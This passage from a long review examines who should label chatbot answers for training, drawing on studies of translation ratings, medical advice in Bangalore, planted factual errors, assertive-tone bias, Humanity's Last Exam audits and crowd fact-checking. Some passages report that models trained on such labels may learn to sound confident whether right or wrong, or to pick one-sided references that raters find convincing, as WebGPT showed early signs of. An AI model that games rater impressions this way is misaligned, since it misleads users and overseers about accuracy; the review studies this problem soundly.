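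Freitag and colleagues had another group of professionals mark each translation error by type and severity. Major errors usually carried a penalty of five points and minor errors one point. The best human translation into German lost 0.75 points per segment on average, and the best machine translation lost 2.02. Accuracy errors account for 0.93 of the 1.27-point difference and fluency errors for 0.33. Nearly three-quarters of the human advantage therefore came from matching the meaning of the English more closely, which someone who reads only the German cannot judge. In the terms used for the painkiller question, comparing these translations is mostly a matter of checking a claim against its source, and less a matter of judging how well the text reads.

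A professional background alone was not enough. The official WMT ratings for German came from a mix of researchers and translators, who gave fewer than one usable rating for every two segments and ranked one of the human translations last out of ten. The professionals in Freitag's study saw the whole document, rated every segment three times and ranked the same translation third. A developer who pays for specialists also has to give them the time and context to use their expertise.

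Freitag and colleagues warn that ratings from inexperienced people can be useful while translations are poor, but that the signal may be lost in noise or bias as quality improves. The same could happen with ratings of chatbot answers. Anyone can choose between a garbled answer and a fluent one, but two answers that both read well may differ in ways that only a trained reader would look for.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked readers to compare imitations of well-known authors by AI and by human writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. Three readers with MFA training all judged a human imitation of Junot Díaz closer to his style than the AI's. One said the human passage had the original's chatty narrator and kept to physical description, while the AI's dwelt on the narrator's feelings and used "overwrought metaphors"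 that the original doesn't contain.

Another reader might enjoy those metaphors and choose the passage for them. If he was asked which passage sounds like Díaz, he has made a mistake that training could have prevented, but there is nothing to correct if he was asked which he would rather read. As the paper's title states, readers preferred the output of AI trained on copyrighted books to that of human writers. A developer therefore has to decide whether the product should write well by a trained writer's standard or please its readers, and should explicitly ask annotators to judge by whichever it chooses.

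### When people accept the wrong advice

People can prefer advice that is bad for them. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) studied this in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*. Their study was set in Bangalore, India, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics, anti-diarrhoea drugs and injections that clinical guidelines advise against. With practising physicians, they wrote chats about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each case, two chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis, but one gave the treatment in the guidelines and the other over-prescribed in the way local patients were used to. For the cold, the first recommended rest, fluids and paracetamol, and the second recommended five days of antibiotics.

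The researchers showed the chats to 100 adults on a large campus, whose jobs ranged from research to kitchen work, and asked which chatbot's advice they would accept. Fifty-four percent chose the over-prescribing chatbot in at least two of the three cases. This is too close to an even split to show that most such people would reject the guidelines, although the paper's abstract says that a majority did. The evidence for a difference by education is much stronger. Among people with a university degree, 64% mostly chose the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those who had left education by the end of school.

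Their reasons made sense from their point of view. One participant asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor and come home without a tablet. Others had recovered after taking antibiotics and concluded that antibiotics worked. Only two of the 100 said they chose the other chatbot because antibiotics don't treat viral infections.

Some participants also called the over-prescribing chatbot smarter, more trustworthy or more empathetic. The chats were nearly identical apart from the treatment, and the researchers swapped the small remaining differences between the two chatbots to rule out their influence. People who liked the advice seem to have credited the chatbot with a better manner as well. This is a problem for developers who ask for separate labels on tone and accuracy, because an annotator's opinion of the advice can affect her label for tone. Telling annotators to assume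 that both answers are accurate may help, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

A second group of 100 people compared the over-prescribing chatbot with one that followed the guidelines and added a short explanation. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. This time 85% of people mostly chose the guideline advice. Because the explanation included which treatment doctors prefer, the result shows that people would listen to a reason, but not that they could tell a good reason from a bad one. The researchers did not test whether a confident false explanation would have worked just as well.

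These participants answered much the same question as a general rater who picks the better of two medical answers, although they were not annotators and nobody trained a model on their choices. A reward model trained on the choices of the less educated half of the first group would have learned to favour unnecessary drugs. One trained on the graduates' choices would have tended to disfavour them, although neither group consisted of medical specialists.

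### Specialists who disagree with each other

Hiring specialists gives a developer a consistent standard only if the specialists largely agree on what counts as good. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine people who scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. Three came from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, with 6.4 years of experience on average. They were well placed to judge whether a product was technically sound, but they also had to score its market size and competitive advantage.

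About three months later, the researchers asked them to score some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point, more often up than down. There may have been very few repeated scores, since all the reported percentages are multiples of one eighth. Still, the result fits with OpenAI's finding that its own researchers agreed on only 73% of summaries of ordinary Reddit posts.

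Lin and colleagues also tried to make a language model reproduce each person's scores. Before any adjustment, its scores exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The experts' standards must therefore have differed, although these figures don't measure how often the experts agreed with one another. After the researchers adjusted the model using a few of each expert's scores, it matched about 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think that technical validity can be judged mainly from the proposal itself, while innovativeness depends on outside knowledge and values. The model was small by current standards, which may explain some of the failure.

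For seven of the nine experts, the model did worse when the researchers added the criteria that the expert claimed to use. The experts may not have been able to put their standards fully into words, or they may have worked out the criteria only when they filled in the questionnaire, after scoring. Either way, general raters who follow a rubric based on an interview with a specialist may not give the labels that she would have given.

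Professional translators also disagree, even when they mark specific errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of translators was 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. This agreement is higher than other ways of rating translations have produced, and the method has become a common reference in WMT's tests of automatic scoring. A specialist's quality label is still, to a considerable degree, one person's opinion, so a developer who can afford only one specialist per answer should not treat that specialist's label as the correct one.

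### Whose verdict should count

One argument for having the intended users rate helpfulness is that a helpful answer serves the person who asked, and that person knows best what they wanted. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this in one of their four datasets, where the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with the recipients' more closely than the experts' ratings did (median κ of 0.33 versus 0.11). But Kumar and colleagues caution that both the recipients and the crowd may have given high marks out of politeness, in which case their agreement means little.

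Users also have a claim to judge helpfulness because they live with the result. Stiennon and colleagues argue that when people might disagree about how a model should behave, the labellers should include members of the groups it will affect. But the general raters a company hires may not resemble those groups. Nearly half of the OpenAI contractors surveyed were American and almost a third Filipino. Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. In Bangalore, a panel of graduates would have misjudged what patients without a degree find acceptable. A developer who defers to users' judgement has to recruit people like them, which may be harder than finding people with degrees.

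Specialists are better placed to judge helpfulness when users can't tell what is wrong with an answer, even after using it. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold will recover, as she would have without them, and may wrongly conclude that they worked. Someone who reads a smooth German translation may never learn that the English original meant something else. In such cases, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the answer helped her, and asking more users will not help because they all lack the same information.

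Much of this conflict goes away if developers ask what users would prefer once they know what the specialist knows. The second half of the Bangalore study comes close to testing this. As with the panel on painkiller advice, a specialist could write a short note explaining the consequences of each answer to people like the intended users. If most of them then change their minds, their first preference was based on missing information, and the developer should not train on it. If they keep to their choice, it more likely reflects taste or circumstances, which the specialist has no special authority to overrule. Some of the people in Bangalore who stayed with the over-prescribing chatbot liked how brief it was, and a developer could make a chatbot just as brief without having it over-prescribe antibiotics.

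The method works only if the specialists agree on what to write. Kumar and colleagues recommend measuring how well specialists agree before judging anyone else against them. In their study, the experts agreed well on whether a reply explored the person's feelings, and the crowd did not match them, so the experts were probably using a skill that the crowd lacked. The experts agreed poorly on whether a reply was easy to understand, so paying three professors to judge this would not have given a developer a clearer standard than the crowd's.

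Informing users also doesn't resolve cases in which other people are harmed. A patient may understand that antibiotics won't cure her cold and still want them, just in case. Raghunath and colleagues cite estimates that antimicrobial resistance, to which such overuse contributes, directly causes more than a million deaths a year. The patient is right about what would satisfy her, but the developer still has good reason not to reward the answer she prefers.

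## Factual labels: what general raters miss

The claim that antibiotics cure colds is false whatever anyone prefers, so a rater who accepts it has made a mistake. The remedy depends on whether she knew too little to see the error, had no time to check, or noticed it and preferred the answer anyway. Most studies of factual labelling count mistakes without separating these causes, but their designs often give clues about which one applies.

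### Planted errors in everyday answers

Anyone could have caught some of the errors that Wu and Aji used. For each of their 40 everyday questions, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer, three answers with increasingly severe factual errors and two in the style of English learners. Each answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed its instructions. One question asked how to deal with stress, and the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

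On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 377 crowd workers compared every pair of answers in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. The 20 people with master's degrees judged 200 of those comparisons.

Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess organisations use to rank players. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 points. When A meets B, A's expected score is

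$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current ratings, a win counts as 1 and a tie as ½. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores. If two answers start level, each expects 0.5, so the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. The last column of the table applies the formula to the final ratings.

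| Which answer is... | Judges | Correct answer | Several major errors | Expected score of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better overall? | Crowd | 1091 | 1025 | 59% |
| better overall? | Experts | 1162 | 892 | 83% |
| more helpful? | Crowd | 1045 | 1037 | 51% |
| more helpful? | Experts | 1208 | 1015 | 75% |
| more accurate? (50-word versions) | Crowd | 963 | 955 | 51% |
| more accurate? (50-word versions) | Experts | 1040 | 787 | 81% |

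The crowd workers' overall choices favoured the correct answer only slightly. They rated the 100-word answers with major errors above correct answers of 50 words (1025 to 970), while the experts rated the short correct answers higher (1029 to 892).

The crowd rated the two sets of answers almost equally on helpfulness. Wu and Aji had defined helpfulness as relevance, depth and whether the answer addresses the question, so a worker who took this literally could call the flute-and-yoga answer helpful. But the workers were no better at separating the short answers when asked about accuracy. A developer who collected only their helpfulness labels would have had almost no sign that one set of answers was badly wrong. Adding a separate accuracy label would not have helped much, because such a label is useful only if the people giving it check the facts.

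The experts' ratings are less certain than the crowd's. Some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of the experts' comparisons, so an expert rating could easily be off by 50 points or more. The 270-point gap on overall quality is too large for such errors to explain. The low agreement between crowd and experts (κ = 0.08) is weaker evidence about facts, because it covers all the pairs, including many in which neither answer contained a factual error.

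### Errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied errors that models made without being told to. They gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of Prolific workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, an irrelevant passage or an unjustified refusal to answer.

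The researchers then used a Lasso regression, which sets the weakest effects to zero, to estimate how many points each kind of error took off a text's score. Refusals lowered scores the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, and so did "inconsistency", where the text misrepresented something in the user's request, such as the article it was supposed to summarise.

This could mean that people notice factual errors but don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because crowd workers also marked the errors. If they missed many, texts with errors would have been marked error-free, and the estimated penalty for an error would be too low.

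A second experiment suggests that crowd workers overlooked many factual errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular style, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the three researchers carefully marked a sample of 300. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

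| Style the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked factual errors least often in the assertive answers, but the researchers marked errors in a quarter of them, about twice the rate for cautious answers. The workers marked errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The workers seem to have trusted a sure tone more than complex language, which made little difference to their marks.

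The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were testing. They also marked only about 60 answers in each style, so each of their percentages could be off by five points or more. The difference between their figures for assertive and cautious answers may therefore be partly chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But chance can't explain why the workers found so few errors in the assertive answers. Part of the reason may be that Hosking and colleagues used the workers' most common verdict on each answer, which drops an error that only one worker noticed.

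Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. A model trained on such scores could learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

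General impressions affected the factual labels too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written to a different question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though the mismatch didn't make its statements any less true. Similarly, people in Bangalore who liked a chatbot's advice also gave it more credit for its manner. A factual label can therefore partly reflect the rater's opinion of the whole answer.

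Workers who went through the list of errors before scoring overall quality gave scores that followed the errors more closely than did workers who never saw the list. Putting the factual check first on a labelling screen therefore makes errors count for more in the overall score, but only the errors that the worker finds.

### Medical answers that sounded right

An untrained reader may miss the errors in a medical answer however carefully she reads. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Their combined judgments placed 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

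In the main test, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Their average trust ratings on a five-point scale were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85, respectively. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

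The comparison with doctors mostly reflects how the answers were written. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and one doctor's advice on taping fingers is full of typing errors. For a developer choosing annotators, it matters more that participants accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. Suppose a labelling task drew half its answers from each group. A rater who judged as these participants did would correctly accept 95% of the first half and correctly reject 13% of the second. Her label accuracy would be (95 + 13) / 2 = 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

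That figure may understate the participants' ability to spot errors. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low-accuracy, so some answers in that group may have been incomplete or doubtful without being wrong. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

GPT-3 is long out of date, but Shekar and colleagues expected their findings to hold for newer models because those can still make things up. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) provides a small update with three models from 2025. Each model answered the same 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers on scales of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which.

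| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The laypeople's trust ratings ranked the models in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings, but the gap between the top and bottom models was only 0.15 points for trust, compared with 0.54 for accuracy. Ratings for ease of understanding ranked the models in the opposite order, so a developer who used them to reward clear answers would have favoured the model that physicians thought least accurate.

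Trust also poorly predicted the accuracy of individual answers. Its correlation with the physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. Inconsistent ratings explain some of the low correlations. The reliability of each group's average rating was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even complete underlying agreement would give a correlation of only about 0.5. With 30 questions per model, the three correlations may also differ by chance.

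The laypeople in the study were about 25 years old on average, and half were still studying for a bachelor's degree. Afolabi and colleagues asked them whether an answer sounded reliable and believable, so the study can't show how well laypeople detect errors. But preference labels often record much the same kind of impression, and the laypeople's impressions hardly differed between answers that physicians found clearly different.

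The physicians' ratings also suggest that the problem has shifted since 2023 from invented facts toward missing information. They reported invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for each model, and the models differed most in completeness. Length may explain some of that difference, since the models had been told to be concise and Claude had a limit of 300 tokens (roughly 200 words). Even so, an untrained reader would find a missing warning much harder to spot than a made-up form of yoga.

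### Too little knowledge or too little time

The "inconsistency" errors that Hosking and colleagues counted help to separate these two causes, because a worker needed only the article on the screen to see that a summary misrepresented it. Workers still missed many of these errors, so lack of knowledge was not the whole problem. They marked inconsistencies in 5.0% of the answers without a set style, while the researchers marked them in 15.2%. For assertive answers, the figures were 2.6% and 19.3%.

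The raters probably had too little time. Their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Each pair of answers paid £0.60, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time she had to read the request and both answers, consider at least seven kinds of error, score overall quality and look up any doubtful facts. Specialist training such as a medical degree wouldn't have made this much quicker for a product description or instructions for making sloe gin.

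Wu and Aji's experts were probably more careful than the crowd workers, not better informed. They spent about two minutes on each pair, and a person doesn't need a master's degree to doubt a claim that drinking ten cups of coffee a day relieves stress. Wu and Aji don't report how long the crowd workers took, only that they had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting an answer. Most people need longer than that to read two 100-word answers, let alone check them.

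If raters miss errors because they rush, a developer can keep the same raters and pay them to spend longer on each answer. But the extra time helps only if they use it to check the false claim, and they may see no reason to doubt one that sounds sensible, like the claim about long-term use in the painkiller example. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study were about as likely to say they would look for more information after a high-accuracy answer as after a low-accuracy one. Asking raters to check every factual claim avoids this problem but takes much longer.

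More time won't be enough when raters can't interpret what they find, such as the rate ratios in the painkiller example. No study described here tested laypeople on specialist medical claims with ample time and a search engine, so these results don't show how many errors would remain. Developers can test this on their own material by giving the same answers to two groups of general raters, one working at normal speed and the other with plenty of time and instructions to look up each claim. Errors that the second group misses but specialists catch are good candidates for specialist labelling.

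The third possibility, that raters notice an error and prefer the answer anyway, is the hardest to test. In Wu and Aji's study, asking directly about accuracy barely changed the crowd workers' judgment of the short answers, which suggests that most workers hadn't noticed the errors. A project team can check for this by asking raters who chose a false answer to point out anything untrue in it. If they can, they need clearer instructions about how much errors should count rather than more training in the subject.

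### When specialists are wrong

Specialists make factual mistakes too, especially on hard questions and when they are in a hurry. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test for AI models made up of 2,500 very difficult questions from academics and other subject experts. Each question was supposed to have a known, unambiguous answer that was easy to verify but hard to find quickly online. Graduate-level reviewers commented on the questions before the organisers and expert reviewers approved them.

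In 2025, FutureHouse checked 321 of the chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and one of its AI tools for searching scientific literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which had helped create the exam, later did its own check and found an 18% error rate. Even at the lower rate, a person who answered every question correctly would match the official answer only 82% of the time.

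The errors were again partly due to haste. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

The organisers made matters worse by rejecting any question that leading AI models could answer correctly. A wrong official answer helps a question survive this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers. If models fail to match the official answer on 98% of those 50 and on 20% of the other 950, the exam keeps 49 questions with wrong answers and 190 with right ones. The filter has raised the error rate from 5% to about 21%. A labelling project that keeps only the items on which its model disagrees with a specialist has the same problem, so those items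 need a second check.

In a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the whole exam, combining reviews by subject experts with repeated attempts by AI models to answer each question. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected and approved 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The almost three-quarters that they didn't accept unchanged can't all be counted as wrong official answers, because some faults lay in the question, such as a missing assumption, and they left a question as uncertain if they lacked the expertise to settle it.

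The auditors then tested eight models on both versions of the exam. Scores were 7 to 10 percentage points higher overall on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original question or answer was faulty. The models had therefore lost many marks for answers that the auditors accept. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because AI models helped find the faults and propose corrections, although human experts made the final decisions. The auditors also work for Alibaba, which develops its own models.

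These error rates don't carry over to ordinary specialist labelling. A pharmacist who checks advice about ibuprofen is checking familiar material, while the exam's contributors were writing questions at the edge of what their fields know, and the filter then selected many of their mistakes. But the audits do show that a degree can't make up for a rushed check. A labelling project could also copy Zhai and colleagues, who recorded why each uncertain question was uncertain and what kind of expert could resolve it, instead of forcing a verdict.

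Knowing who wrote an answer can also bias specialists. Shekar and colleagues had three of their original physicians rate answers from doctors and from GPT-3, knowing which were which, while six other physicians rated both without knowing. The six who didn't know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy, while the three who did rated the AI's answers as clearly less accurate. The researchers interpret this as bias against answers labelled as AI, though some of the contrast may come from differences between the two groups of physicians.

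The physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy also knew that an AI had written them, which may have made their ratings too severe. If so, some of the answers they labeled low-accuracy were sound, and the members of the public who called those answers valid were right. A developer can easily avoid this problem by hiding from specialists who or what wrote each answer, at least until they have recorded their labels.

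## Ways to check facts without a specialist on every item

Few developers can pay a specialist to read every answer, and specialists in a hurry may mislabel answers, as the audits of *Humanity's Last Exam* showed. Developers have therefore looked for ways to label factual accuracy without subject expertise. These methods work well on some kinds of error and hardly at all on others.

### Asking whether a source supports the claim

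OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted passages as references for its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argued that judging an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. So they didn't require contractors to do their own research, and asked them to judge only whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference supported it or it was common knowledge.

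A contractor read the question, then the first answer and its references. She rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how relevant each claim was and how well the references supported it. After doing the same for the second answer, she compared the two on several points and chose the more useful one overall, giving most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, but OpenAI did not match them to questions by subject.

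The contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. These figures are for the overall choice, so they don't show how accurately contractors judged whether sources supported the claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They collected chatbot answers to 85 questions about misleading claims on Japanese social media and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three workers from a professional annotation company decided whether web pages supported or refuted each claim, and saved the passage they relied on. Two other annotators then relabelled 50 claims using the saved passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them.

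So people can label support consistently once they have the right passage. But the second pair of annotators could not have noticed a different passage with evidence against the claim. Suppose the chatbot's first answer about ibuprofen had cited the study that Medsafe describes and correctly stated that adding an NSAID to one blood-pressure drug was not associated with a higher rate of kidney injury. Medsafe is a reliable source and supports the claim, but the finding doesn't apply to the woman because she takes two such drugs. A rater who saw only the quoted passage would mark the claim as supported, and might prefer the answer because of its citation.

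Nakano and colleagues recognised this danger in their own method, which rewards a model for choosing references that contractors find convincing, even if those references give a one-sided picture. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether people succeed if they dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and quoted an unreliable source. As one remedy, they suggest training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that the rater sees both.

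Raters may be fairly good at recognising a disreputable source. In *DeepStress* (2026), three annotators read 50 documents that a model had written to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and accurate or inaccurate. Their labels matched the intended trustworthiness 96.4% of the time and the intended accuracy 85.5%. Some planted errors were easy for someone who knew the topic to spot but plausible to others. A general rater is therefore more likely to miss a mistake on a respectable-looking page than to accept an obviously dubious page.

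Developers can also decide in advance which sources to accept. Niwa and colleagues allowed only 1,397 web domains, including those of Japanese government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies, and excluded two fact-checking sites that might have revealed the verdict. They also dated each label, because 46% of the questions have answers that can change, such as whether the Apple Vision Pro has a Formula 1 app. A pharmacist could draw up a similar list of sources once for a whole project on medicines. The list would keep out bad pages, but raters would still need to see more than the sentence a model quoted.

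### Combining many untrained judgements

When an answer comes without sources, a developer can ask several general raters whether it is true and average their replies. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected as possibly needing a check. Each of 1,128 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated their accuracy on seven scales, without doing any research. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. They were experts in checking news but not specialists in the articles' subjects.

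The three fact-checkers all gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When the laypeople could see who had published an article, the average rating of eight of them correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which is not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, which is significantly higher than 0.62.

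That doesn't quite make the crowd better than a fact-checker. The average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so anyone's ratings will tend to correlate better with the average. If a fourth fact-checker were like the other three, we would expect a correlation with their average of

$$\frac{0.62}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.62)/3}} \approx 0.72$$

By this standard, 22 laypeople do somewhat worse than one additional professional, but they are still useful, especially on clear cases. Among articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, a large crowd rated a true article above an untrue one at least 90% of the time. Among the rest, it did so 74% to 78% of the time.

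A second study, *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. It collected 12,883 judgements of 135 popular news stories from ordinary people and professional fact-checkers, all within 72 hours of publication. No method of combining the ordinary people's judgements matched the professionals, even with machine learning, but the best methods came close. CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study, reports in *A Modest Ox* that the top two scored 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4%. These were the best of many methods, so their scores may partly reflect luck. Most of the machine-learning methods did no better than simple rules such as a majority vote. The crowds did best when they included only people who knew a lot about politics, which suggests that relevant knowledge matters even for news.

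Allen's laypeople did no research, and studies of whether searching online helps have had mixed results. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments and found that searching can make people more likely to believe a false story. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, however, 104 people who had watched misleading videos found them less credible after an internet search, with the average score for content falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The effect probably depends on what the search brings up. Health authorities had published a great deal about COVID-19, while someone who searches for the wording of a new false story may find mostly pages that repeat it.

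A list of approved sources reduces this risk but may leave raters without an answer. Niwa and colleagues gave their annotators an average of about nine approved pages per claim, and almost every claim had at least one, but the annotators still left 29% of the claims undecided. Marking a claim "undecided" is better than guessing, and it shows the developer which claims need someone with more knowledge or better sources.

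News may also be easier for crowds to check than other subjects. Allen and colleagues note that results depend on which statements people judge. Almost anyone can tell that the Earth is round and not a cube, but few people know whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep at its deepest point. A false news story may have a sensational headline or an unfamiliar publisher, and readers can compare it with what they know of public events. A chatbot's answer about the kidneys may give readers fewer such clues, because it is written in the same fluent style whether it is right or wrong.

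Raters without pharmaceutical training are also likely to share the same mistakes. Allen and colleagues balanced their crowds politically so that errors caused by party loyalty could partly cancel out, but people without this training lack much the same knowledge whatever their politics. If each of 25 raters independently has a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, the majority will be right 85% of the time. If a misleading claim lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 15% of the time, and adding more raters will lower that figure further. The members of the public in Shekar and colleagues' study accepted most of the low-accuracy medical answers, and a larger panel would probably have done the same.

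Crowds may still be able to check some scientific claims. Allen and colleagues cite earlier work in which lay ratings closely followed expert ratings on scientific topics where experts largely agreed. Laypeople may already have heard whether vaccines cause autism, for example, but they are much less likely to have heard about the combined effect of ibuprofen, ramipril and a water tablet.

### Checking one claim at a time

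A long answer is easier to check in pieces. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses a language model to do all of the checking. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), SAFE divides an answer into individual claims and writes search queries for each one. It then reviews the search results in several steps and labels each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

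*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowd annotators on 72% of claims and was right in 76% of a random sample of 100 disagreements. If that sample was typical, SAFE was right and the crowd wrong on about 21% of all claims (0.28 × 0.76), and the reverse was true of at most 7%, so SAFE was clearly more accurate than those annotators. These figures don't show how often the two agreed on a wrong label, which is the main worry with specialist claims.

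Even splitting an answer into claims takes care, because a claim can lose details needed to check it. The ibuprofen answer included the claim "ibuprofen is fine with your tablets", which a checker can't assess without knowing that the tablets are ramipril and a diuretic. If the rewritten claim mentions only "blood pressure tablets", the checker may find support for a different, safer combination. Niwa and colleagues had a model fill in missing names, times and causes before anyone checked a claim.

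Niwa and colleagues also tested two newer models, asking GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 to label 1,738 of the claims as supported, refuted or undecided, with varying amounts of help. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the three labels so that a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.31.

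| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that the annotators relied on | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the page containing that passage | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages, one with that passage | 0.70 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 both needed evidence, and did about as well with ten pages as with one. Four smaller open models were worse at choosing among pages, and labelled far too many claims as supported when they were also given the question and the full answer. One of them, given the deciding passage, labelled 54% of claims as supported when the claim was shown alone and 93% when the surrounding answer was included. Adding this context changed the labels from GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 much less. But the extracts always included the passage that the annotators had relied on, and a checker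 that does its own searching may never find it.

With the long extract, the two larger models each labelled about 74% of claims correctly, compared with 53% for labelling every claim as supported. Both did worse on the claims that mattered most, those that directly answer the user's question. If a user asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim about the charge is direct and one about hospital fees is supplementary. Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of direct claims and 77% of supplementary ones. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 71% and 75%, a difference that could be chance. Most claims are supplementary, so a checker's overall accuracy can hide mistakes about the answer itself.

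Other recent comparisons are more favourable to models. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 factual claims and agreed on 73.0% of them, while the small model gpt-5-nano agreed with the two students on 76.5% and 77.0%. By this measure the model was about as good as another student, but nobody had established which labels were right. In *CAAFC* (2026), three postgraduate volunteers judged claims using supplied evidence. Their majority vote agreed with the models' verdict at a κ of 0.946, but this covers only claims on which all the models gave the same verdict, which were probably easier.

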